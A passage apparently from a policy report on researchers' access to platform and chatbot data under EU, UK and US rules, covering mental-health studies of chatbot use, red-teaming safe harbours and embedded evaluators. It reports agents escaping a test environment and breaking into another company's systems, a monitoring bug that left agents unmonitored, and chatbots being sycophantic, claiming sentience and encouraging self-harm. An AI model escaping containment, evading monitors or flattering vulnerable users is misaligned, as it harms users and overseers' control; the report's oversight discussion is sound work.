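Many research teams lack the skills to complete the paperwork. According to Bruns' notes, applicants need a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment, and security that follows the international standards ISO 27001 and 27002. A psychologist cannot produce these without lawyers and computing staff, who may be available at a large university but not at a small institute. Alamercery described a cultural gap between regulators and researchers, since regulators want fully documented files and very precise requests. GESIS has begun to advise applicants, and the national regulators are writing guidance.

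Researchers who want to compare platforms must file a separate application for each one. This matters for research on teenagers, who use several services in an evening. A study of dieting content on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube would need three applications, and a refusal or long dispute over one could spoil the comparison.

Applicants must also precisely describe data they have never seen. The catalogues should solve this problem, and the regulation requires companies to update them as they identify new risks, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared the catalogues that companies had published since November 2025. Meta and Google mostly pointed to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests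 and documents on moderation. Zalando is much smaller than the other companies, which suggests that fuller catalogues are feasible. Researchers can request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that the data exist. Weller pointed them to work by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of records that platforms keep internally.

Neither the act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell studied ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft rules. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com argued that the word should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. If both arguments succeeded, researchers would have little left to request. Annabell worries that numerical data will become the default, which would disadvantage researchers who work with texts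 and documents. A sociologist who wants to know why a company changed its rules on dieting posts needs the company's internal reasoning as well as the number of posts it removed. The examples in the regulation are broad enough to support some requests of this kind, but no regulator has yet had to rule on one publicly.

Article 40 provides no research money. Applicants have to disclose their funding and can apply while a grant decision is pending, but they must find the money for salaries and computing themselves. A working group convened by Columbia World Projects (2025) and the Hertie School in Berlin consulted more than 120 experts on the gaps in access to social media data and on where public and private funders could fill them. At the Paris meeting, Marie Zins, a commissioner of the French data protection authority, warned that the best-resourced teams might be the ones to benefit from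 a similar EU scheme for health data. The same could easily happen with platform data, because researchers bear the cost of a strong application before anyone has agreed to share data.

### Privacy, trade secrets and reliability

The platforms have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that some of the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. Her reply is persuasive for public posts, but less so for the records that the Dutch psychologist wants. A log of everything a 15-year-old saw on Instagram may reveal her health, sexuality or politics, and someone might still recognise her after her name is removed. The people in Meta's feed experiments had agreed to take part, but the girls in the psychologist's study may never have consented to the use of their data, because researchers under Article 40(4) are expected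 to rely on public interest or legitimate interest as their legal ground for using personal data.

The regulation addresses much of this concern by letting the regulator require a secure processing environment, where each researcher has a personal login and sees only the approved data, and every access is recorded. But each safeguard makes the research slower or narrower. Alamercery acknowledged a tension between keeping the data secure and keeping it usable.

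Companies also have a reasonable interest in protecting trade secrets. A competitor could profit from the details of a ranking system, and spammers could use them to push their posts up the feed. The Commission decided that commercial considerations should not automatically lead to refusal, but that they can justify stricter conditions of access. A company that fears a leak can therefore argue for a secure environment, but it cannot argue for refusing access on that ground alone.

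According to Annabell, Meta raised a different objection, insisting that companies should not have to create new data by building new logging systems. This is a fair reading of a right of access, and the regulation accepts that a company may lack the data requested. But companies decide what they log, so if Meta kept no record of how long users looked at each post, the psychologist could not obtain one even if the risk were serious.

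Even complete data come from the company under study, and Alamercery said researchers would have to check them against other material, such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X could provide a more direct check, by letting researchers compare the extension's record with the platform's log for consenting volunteers.

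### The case against X

The Commission, which has final responsibility for enforcing Article 40, has so far acted on access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) explains that the decision rested on three findings, one of which was that X had made it unduly difficult for researchers to get public data. The fine covered all three, so it does not show how large the penalty would be for obstructing researchers alone.

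The Commission was not satisfied with X's first proposals for improvement, but accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026. X agreed to state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may scrape public data. It promised to process applications faster and without unnecessary questions, so that it would no longer exclude eligible researchers "in error". It also promised free access to its API, which lets programs request data in bulk.

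In an opinion of 15 June, the Board for Digital Services, which coordinates oversight of the act, judged the proposed changes partially adequate but considered the audit measures and the plan as a whole insufficient, The Brussels Times reports. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider when it carries out the plan. X has six months to carry it out, and must then submit an independent audit and follow every recommendation the auditor makes.

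A tracker at the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project that follows applications under Article 40, gives some idea of how much X would have to change. Researchers send the project their correspondence with platforms. By late July 2026, none of the tracked applications to X had led to direct access, according to Samuel. X had rejected some applicants outright and sent others what looked like prepared follow-up questions, sometimes over several rounds. Because contributing is voluntary, and researchers whom a platform has treated badly may be more likely to contribute, the tracker can't be used to calculate a true rejection rate. Still, its records are consistent with what the Commission found in its own investigation.

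Samuel is cautious about the outcome. The Commission has disclosed few details of the remedies, and X may have offered them mainly to avoid daily penalties. X is also challenging the decision in court, and a judgment in its favour could weaken the duties of every other platform. The obligation to share public data has applied since about 2023, but researchers will probably not know before 2027 whether X complies with it. Non-public data are harder to share than public posts. If a company resists a reasoned request for them as X resisted requests for public data, the dispute could last longer than the research project.

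### ChatGPT as a search engine

Until 2026, the act's strictest rules applied only to social networks, shops, search engines and similar sites. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The act has no category for large AI services, so the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which answers prompts and can search the web to do so. The additional duties begin in January 2027. The Commission and the Irish regulator will supervise compliance together, so requests for ChatGPT's non-public data will join those already waiting with the Irish regulator.

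From then on, vetted researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks from OpenAI. The clearest cases concern search. For example, a political scientist could ask which sources ChatGPT cited to users who searched for information about a candidate in the weeks before an election. A media researcher could ask how often users open the news articles that an answer draws on, which would help show whether publishers lose readers. OpenAI has also announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the company will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a register of the adverts. Researchers could also request data on how advertisers target users.

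The right to public data will probably yield less, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private, while a social network displays the posts of millions of people. Outsiders can see the answers to their own prompts, but they could already study those before the designation.

Whether the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web remains disputed. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that these are only some of ChatGPT's users there. They also see an argument for including the rest, because the act requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the Commission has claimed the power to investigate the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable",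 according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Against this, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its private messages. The Commission's notice lists users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess, but the same list applies to Reddit and Roblox, so it does not settle the question.

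Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the search function alone may let researchers study the model to some extent, because the model's training and design affect which sources it selects and how it presents them. That would help research on misinformation much more than research on heavy users who talk to the chatbot every night and never trigger a search. For research on chatbots and mental health, how much of the chatbot the designation covers may matter more than whether it is designated at all.

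Researchers could also cite the platforms' own risk reports when they request data. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that Google's 2026 report added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Under the regulation, data catalogues should cover the risks that companies identify, so researchers can reasonably ask Google which data it used to identify these risks, at least for its designated services.

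EU legislators could also decide the matter themselves. The Commission has begun evaluating the act, including which services it covers, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The United Kingdom: a power without a procedure

British researchers have no comparable right to data about risks in their own country. The government can create one through regulations under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. At the end of March 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had not yet published a consultation on such regulations (Parallel Parliament's *Internet: Safety* (2026)).

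The delay affects regulators and ministers as well as academics. Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026), by an independent taskforce led by Katharine Dommett and Amy Orben, concludes that the loss of platforms' research tools makes it harder to judge whether measures against online harm work. Britain may therefore regulate platforms under its Online Safety Act without independent evidence on whether the rules protect people.

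The taskforce considers an independent data intermediary the most significant of the three routes that Boutopoulou and her colleagues proposed for it. This body would help accredit researchers, govern the use of data, arrange secure access and act as a single point of contact for researchers and platforms. British researchers might then not have to apply to each platform separately, a requirement that slows comparative work in the EU. But the privacy decisions would be no easier, and the government would have to pay for a new institution. The taskforce also wants platforms to keep their APIs, because research on fast-moving events needs data in real time.

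Industry groups are wary of how far the British powers extend. The government could require companies to share data on "online safety matters", a term that Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* describes as potentially very broad. The article also describes the EU's experience as fraught. A narrower definition would give companies more certainty, but it could exclude harms that nobody has yet identified, which are often the reason for requesting data.

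The EU's lead over Britain on data access is smaller in practice than in law. NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, worked with researchers at Cambridge to score 15 large platforms in the EU, the United Kingdom and Brazil on access to users' posts and advertising data. They found access uneven and often limited in all three places.

The difference is clearer for the companies' own risk assessments, which the largest services in the EU must publish along with the auditors' reports. Scott and Jahangir found them long, legalistic and increasingly hard to compare from year to year. In England, the Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, asked the regulator Ofcom for the assessments that platforms had submitted under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom refused. She told a House of Lords committee that without them she could not say whether the act had improved the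 platforms' systems, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘refused commissioner’s requests to see tech companies’ risk assessments’*. Ofcom replied that the law restricts what it can disclose about businesses.

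## Chatbots and mental health: research that needs conversation records

Researchers want to know whether heavy use of a chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent on it. They also want to know whether it can feed delusions or suicidal thoughts, and in whom. Loneliness is common enough to measure among a thousand volunteers, but a study of that size will contain very few suicidal crises or delusions. For all of these harms, researchers also want to see what the chatbot wrote, and companies hold most of the records of those conversations.

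### The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100 each.

The researchers randomly gave participants one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer and more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned participants to have personal, non-personal or open conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with friends and family from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use from 1 to 5.

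At equal amounts of daily use, both voice groups ended less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages faded with longer use. People who had personal conversations ended lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. All these differences were small, at 0.03 or 0.04 points for loneliness.

The trial's best-known result is that participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use. People who had little social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot more, so isolation may have led to heavy use as well as heavy use to isolation. The association was also weak. Participants whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.03 points higher on loneliness and 0.10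 points higher on dependence.

"Heavy use" in this trial was also modest. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and even less about teenagers, since all participants were adults, with an average age of 40. No group went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues note that the season could explain this.

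OpenAI helped by supplying the specially configured accounts and removing personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT, but an outside team could have run much of this trial alone. The two voices differed only in a written instruction to the model, and a team could give similar instructions through the interface that OpenAI sells to software developers. Payments to participants totaled about $98,000. The trial lacked a comparison group of people who used no chatbot for a month, which researchers could include without a company's help.

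### Three million conversations

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used records that only OpenAI had. It analysed more than three million real conversations with 25 automatic classifiers, and no person read the conversations. Each classifier is a question put to a language model, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot has used a pet name.

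The study focused on "power users", who on at least one day ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Among about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. Over the study period, emotional content stayed level or declined for most power users and rose for a few.

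An average across all users would have hidden this small group, and a trial of a thousand people might have missed it. But Phang and colleagues could not tell why some users changed, because OpenAI did not know whether those users had lost a job or a partner. The researchers also received 4,076 answers to a short survey. People who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it, although that comparison could include only about 400 users.

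OpenAI's staff carried out the platform analysis, and the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions. The MIT researchers were least involved in this part of the work, which depended most on company records. In Meta's election studies, outside academics had at least approved the code and analysed the output alongside the company. OpenAI did publish the classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can apply them to conversations they obtain elsewhere.

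### How many people a study of rare harms needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common the most serious signs are. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

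At a rate of 0.15%, a trial of 1,000 people would include one or two such users on average, and the chance of including none is more than one in five. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), and 0.15% of them is more than 1.2 million people.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes far more participants than finding a few cases does. Suppose one version doubled the weekly rate from 0.15% to 0.30%. Researchers would need about 15,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they lost participants at the rate Fang and colleagues did, they would have to enrol about 81,000 people in total. They would need about 287,000 people per group to detect a rise of one-fifth, from 0.15% to 0.18%. A longer trial would record more cases and need fewer people, but it would still cost far more than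 a normal research grant provides. A company that releases an update to some of its users first can reach such numbers in a day.

The percentages are uncertain. OpenAI compares detecting these cases to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector found every real case but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, it would add about 800,000 false cases to the 1.2 million real ones. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change significantly. They are a year old, from when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model.

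Even an exact count could not show how many people the chatbot had harmed. Someone who is already suicidal may confide in a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, and may be better or worse off afterwards. Researchers would need to know what happened next, which may appear in hospital or death records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Case notes describe the illness but seldom include the conversation, so the strongest study of rare harms would link them to the company's chat logs, which usually stop before the outcome.

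### Donated conversations

Users can obtain their own records and give them to researchers. ChatGPT lets people export their history, and Article 15(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of their personal data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which cites this right, analysed histories that 80 people had obtained this way. Because the right belongs to the user, a researcher needs the user's consent but not the company's approval.

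Some collections are now fairly large. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Commercial firms also broker donations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that a data provider had paid people to share. Donated histories have a clear advantage over OpenAI's platform analysis because researchers can ask donors about their health, relationships and life outside the chatbot.

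The main weakness of donated records is that donors may not be representative. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), about 27% of eligible people (767 of 2,884) completed the work and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their logs from the companion service Character.AI with participants who did not. Donors were more often single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being. The difference in well-being is a serious problem because well-being is also the outcome under study. The researchers corrected for it statistically, but such a correction relies on assumptions about people whose logs they never saw.

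Recruitment rules narrow the sample further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes anyone who left after a bad first month. In the Character.AI study, donors could remove sensitive passages before uploading their logs. That option is reasonable, but donors are most likely to use it on passages about self-harm. The samples are also small. At the rate OpenAI reported, a collection of 1,252 users would include about two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

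### Public datasets and company summaries

In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released WildChat, a dataset of about a million chatbot conversations. They offered free access to ChatGPT's models on their own web page to people who agreed to let their conversations be published, so they didn't have to recruit donors one by one. Anyone can now use the dataset to check claims about how people talk to chatbots.

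WildChat is poorly suited to mental health research. People who know that strangers may read their words have reason to hold back. Visitors did not need accounts, so researchers can only roughly track a person over months, and they have no measure of anyone's mood. The models are also several generations old, which fits Strauss and colleagues' description of the available chat data as "old or overly aggregated".

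Anthropic's Clio uses the company's language model, Claude, to summarise conversations, leave out private details and group similar conversations under a short description. Anthropic's analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, and Clio drops groups that are too small. This works well for studying common uses. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek support, advice or companionship. But a minimum group size can remove the rare cases that matter most for mental health research, and summaries of separate conversations do not show one person getting worse over three months. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty in its own safety work, where signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages.

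Clio also covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, as Strauss and colleagues point out. It leaves out people who use companion chatbots that other companies build on Claude. With any company summary, the company decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. OpenAI reported that its update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure measures how well replies followed OpenAI's own guidelines, not whether users felt better. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

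### Logs from people who report harm

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues sought out the rare cases by collecting the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. They found participants through a public call, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

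The team wrote 28 descriptions of things a user or chatbot might do, and a language model marked where each occurred. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After messages in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

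The study describes what happens in such conversations, but it has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter ordinary users just as often, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 became deluded. An inexpensive next step would be to apply the same labels to donated histories from people who report no harm. The labels are imperfect, though. Two team members read all 133 messages that the model had marked as users expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82. The paper also gives two different rates, 17% and 33.3%, for how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts. Companies use similar automatic labelling for their own estimates, and Moore and colleagues recommend caution about those too.

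OpenAI supported this research with a gift and free use of its models, and Google also provided free use of its models. The team still published findings that reflect badly on ChatGPT. It received no records from OpenAI, so its logs came from users and their families. The team asks companies to share anonymised data on harmful events, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm, because these would supply part of the missing comparison.

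A few logs can still be enough to test new products. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals into 677 test conversations. It gave current chatbots the earlier part of each conversation, and their continuations still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Anyone with access to the transcripts can repeat the test when a new model appears, without any company's permission. The test cannot measure how often such conversations occur.

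### What regulators have asked for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered several companies to provide information on how companion chatbots affect children and what the companies do to limit harm. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

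The answers go to the FTC's staff and could include internal research that no outsider has seen. Researchers will see whatever the FTC chooses to publish, which may take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029. In January 2026 a lawyer requested the FTC's internal records on the subject under freedom of information law. His firm had represented a mother who sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Agencies can withhold companies' confidential information from such requests, so this route is unlikely to produce conversation data. The FTC's investigation of AI companies that became public in September 2026 is separate. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer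 Risks*, links it to increasingly autonomous systems.

California's SB 243 will produce public data sooner. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, the law took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Every three hours, operators must remind users under 18 that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish the data, and the reports must not contain personal information.

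The descriptions of procedures will help researchers compare companies, but the counts will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another 1,000, the first may have more users, more distressed users or a more sensitive detector. A company that improves its detector will appear to have a growing problem. Reports would be more informative if they also gave the number of users, their age groups and the detector's error rate, none of which would identify anyone.

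*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York and Connecticut have also passed laws limiting how companion chatbot platforms can operate. Such rules could help researchers indirectly. If a law requires regular break reminders for teenagers in one state, a survey could compare them with teenagers elsewhere before and after the law takes effect. This only works if companies apply the rule state by state, and many may find it simpler to change the product for everyone.

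Neither the FTC's orders nor SB 243 lets researchers request data. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may let them do so in the EU from 2027, for at least part of the service. Both American measures also focus heavily on children, while the best trial so far included only adults.

### The conflict with users' privacy

People tell chatbots things they have told no one else, including symptoms, affairs and suicide plans. They also describe partners, children and colleagues who have not consented to this. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) discusses this using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A user may accept software scanning her messages to offer a helpline number but object to a psychologist reading them.

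Every safeguard limits the research in some way. Phang and colleagues protected users by letting only software process the conversations, so nobody could check the software's labels against the conversations. Such checks can matter a great deal. When Moore and colleagues checked messages marked as violent thoughts, they rejected more than a third. To protect participants, they removed identifying details and will not release the full logs, so other researchers cannot fully check their reading of the logs.

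Anonymity can also disadvantage donors. Under the consent form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, participants could withdraw at any time, but nobody could delete their histories later, because the researchers kept no link between a person and a file. Without that link, researchers also can't ask a donor a year later how she is, or contact her if they find a plan for suicide in her messages. Keeping the link requires a list that could expose every donor if it leaked.

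These conflicts are much milder for some kinds of access. A company could run an outside team's classifiers on its own records and return only totals. The researchers would see no conversations, and the company already scans those conversations for its own purposes. The totals would be enough to learn how common a pattern is and whether a new model changes it. An auditor would have to confirm that the company had run the analysis as agreed.

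Linking conversations to health records requires consent. A company, unlike outside researchers, could invite a random sample of its users and compare those who accept with those who refuse, using only totals for each group's chatbot use. Researchers would then know how unusual their volunteers were. The sample would have to be very large to include enough rare cases, and people experiencing a delusion might refuse or be unable to give meaningful consent.

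The repository of harmful events that Moore and colleagues propose raises the hardest privacy questions, because its purpose is to preserve the most sensitive conversations in detail. Borderline cases are especially difficult because those users have reported no harm and may not know that a detector flagged them. Asking for their consent would reveal that the company had classified them as possibly ill. A secure archive of conversations donated by users who come forward, and by the families of those who have died, would avoid this problem, but it would again miss everyone who stays silent.

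## Permission to test commercial models: safe harbours and evaluators inside companies

Donated conversations show how a chatbot behaved in the past. A researcher can test the current version by opening an account, but safety tests often involve asking for output that the company forbids. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm has to write to it as a person in crisis might, and the company may treat her account like that of someone trying to misuse the product.

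### Terms of service, the law and shallow access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of service for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of the testing that outside safety researchers do and gave the companies the right to close accounts or sue. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Only three of the seven appeared to have an appeals process.

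Longpre and colleagues describe how such rules change research that still goes ahead. Some researchers choose milder topics, share their findings only with friends, or wait to see what happens to whoever publishes first. Many test Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, because no company can cut off a model that runs on the researcher's own computer. The results may not hold for commercial products, however. The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely, as the authors acknowledge, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented.

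American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and a company could try to apply it to a researcher who breaks its terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, which may include software. OpenAI has already made a similar argument in court. When The New York Times sued it over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims partly on the grounds that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

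Every three years, the US government considers exemptions from section 1201. A 2023 petition asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who has the final say, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. Its reasoning suggests that copyright law was a smaller obstacle than the terms of service. The next round is due in 2027, and a new petition would need better evidence that section 1201 itself prevents this research.

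Even a researcher with a secure account sees only what the product shows her. If a chatbot refuses a request, she often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, and the company may change the model during her study. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous tests often need a fixed version of the model, a version without safety training, and some view of the model's internal calculations.

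Companies give more access to evaluators they invite. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such invitations as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and find blind spots. In June 2026, the Californian non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual restrictions and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. An academic with an ordinary account would have had far less access to the model, but could have published without OpenAI's approval.

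Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers share more, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

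The legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. The company would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. The rules would require researchers to test only the systems covered, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Several companies already made similar promises to security researchers, but these covered problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, and excluded tests of whether a model produces hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential to remove that discretion, because researchers whose findings embarrass the company are the most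 likely to need protection.

A promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing an account, so the technical safe harbour covers suspensions. Companies could let universities or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for the data from Meta's election studies. Alternatively, companies could keep control of approval but offer an open appeals process and reinstate wrongly suspended researchers.

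People with bad intentions might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, and that anyone claiming it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This works well for the legal promise, since a court can examine what someone did, but less well for account access, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to block a dangerous series of requests. Approval in advance would solve that problem for researchers at established institutions, but would do little for the artist who investigated Midjourney.

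A company's promise also has no effect on criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, their own protection. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines that research in terms of security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of users would not obviously qualify.

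OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. Official support in the United States has mostly consisted of recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, concluded that safe harbours for third-party evaluators could reveal information that developers do not disclose. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours. They wanted to protect only auditors who follow established practice, so that the protection would not excuse careless work.

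The EU has gone further through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires signatories to have suitably qualified independent evaluators take part in testing, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Signatories also commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules when they test released models. This commitment is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it applies only to companies that sign and is meant for research on the severe risks the code lists.

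### From outside testing to embedded evaluators

A safe harbour protects outsiders who test a product, but it does not let them see how a company uses its own models before release. In 2026, some of the most serious known failures happened during this internal use. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider with an ordinary account could have seen the weakness beforehand.

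METR tried a different approach in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system the company uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues regard this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

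After the Hugging Face attack, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They stayed for six days instead of the planned two, but couldn't question the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators permanently. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators employee-like access. Neither promise depended on a law or on what the other company did.

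Other industries have had embedded inspectors for decades. Charnock and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and that federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. These inspectors answer to the government and have legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator at an AI company has only the rights in its contract.

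### What an agreement has to settle

Access comes first in most negotiations because evaluators can only judge what they see. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to systems, documents and staff. They say the company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should state. They also recommend continuous assessment, because a company may change its models and monitoring soon after an evaluator leaves.

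OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November 2026, are narrower. A commentary by the blogger thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms:

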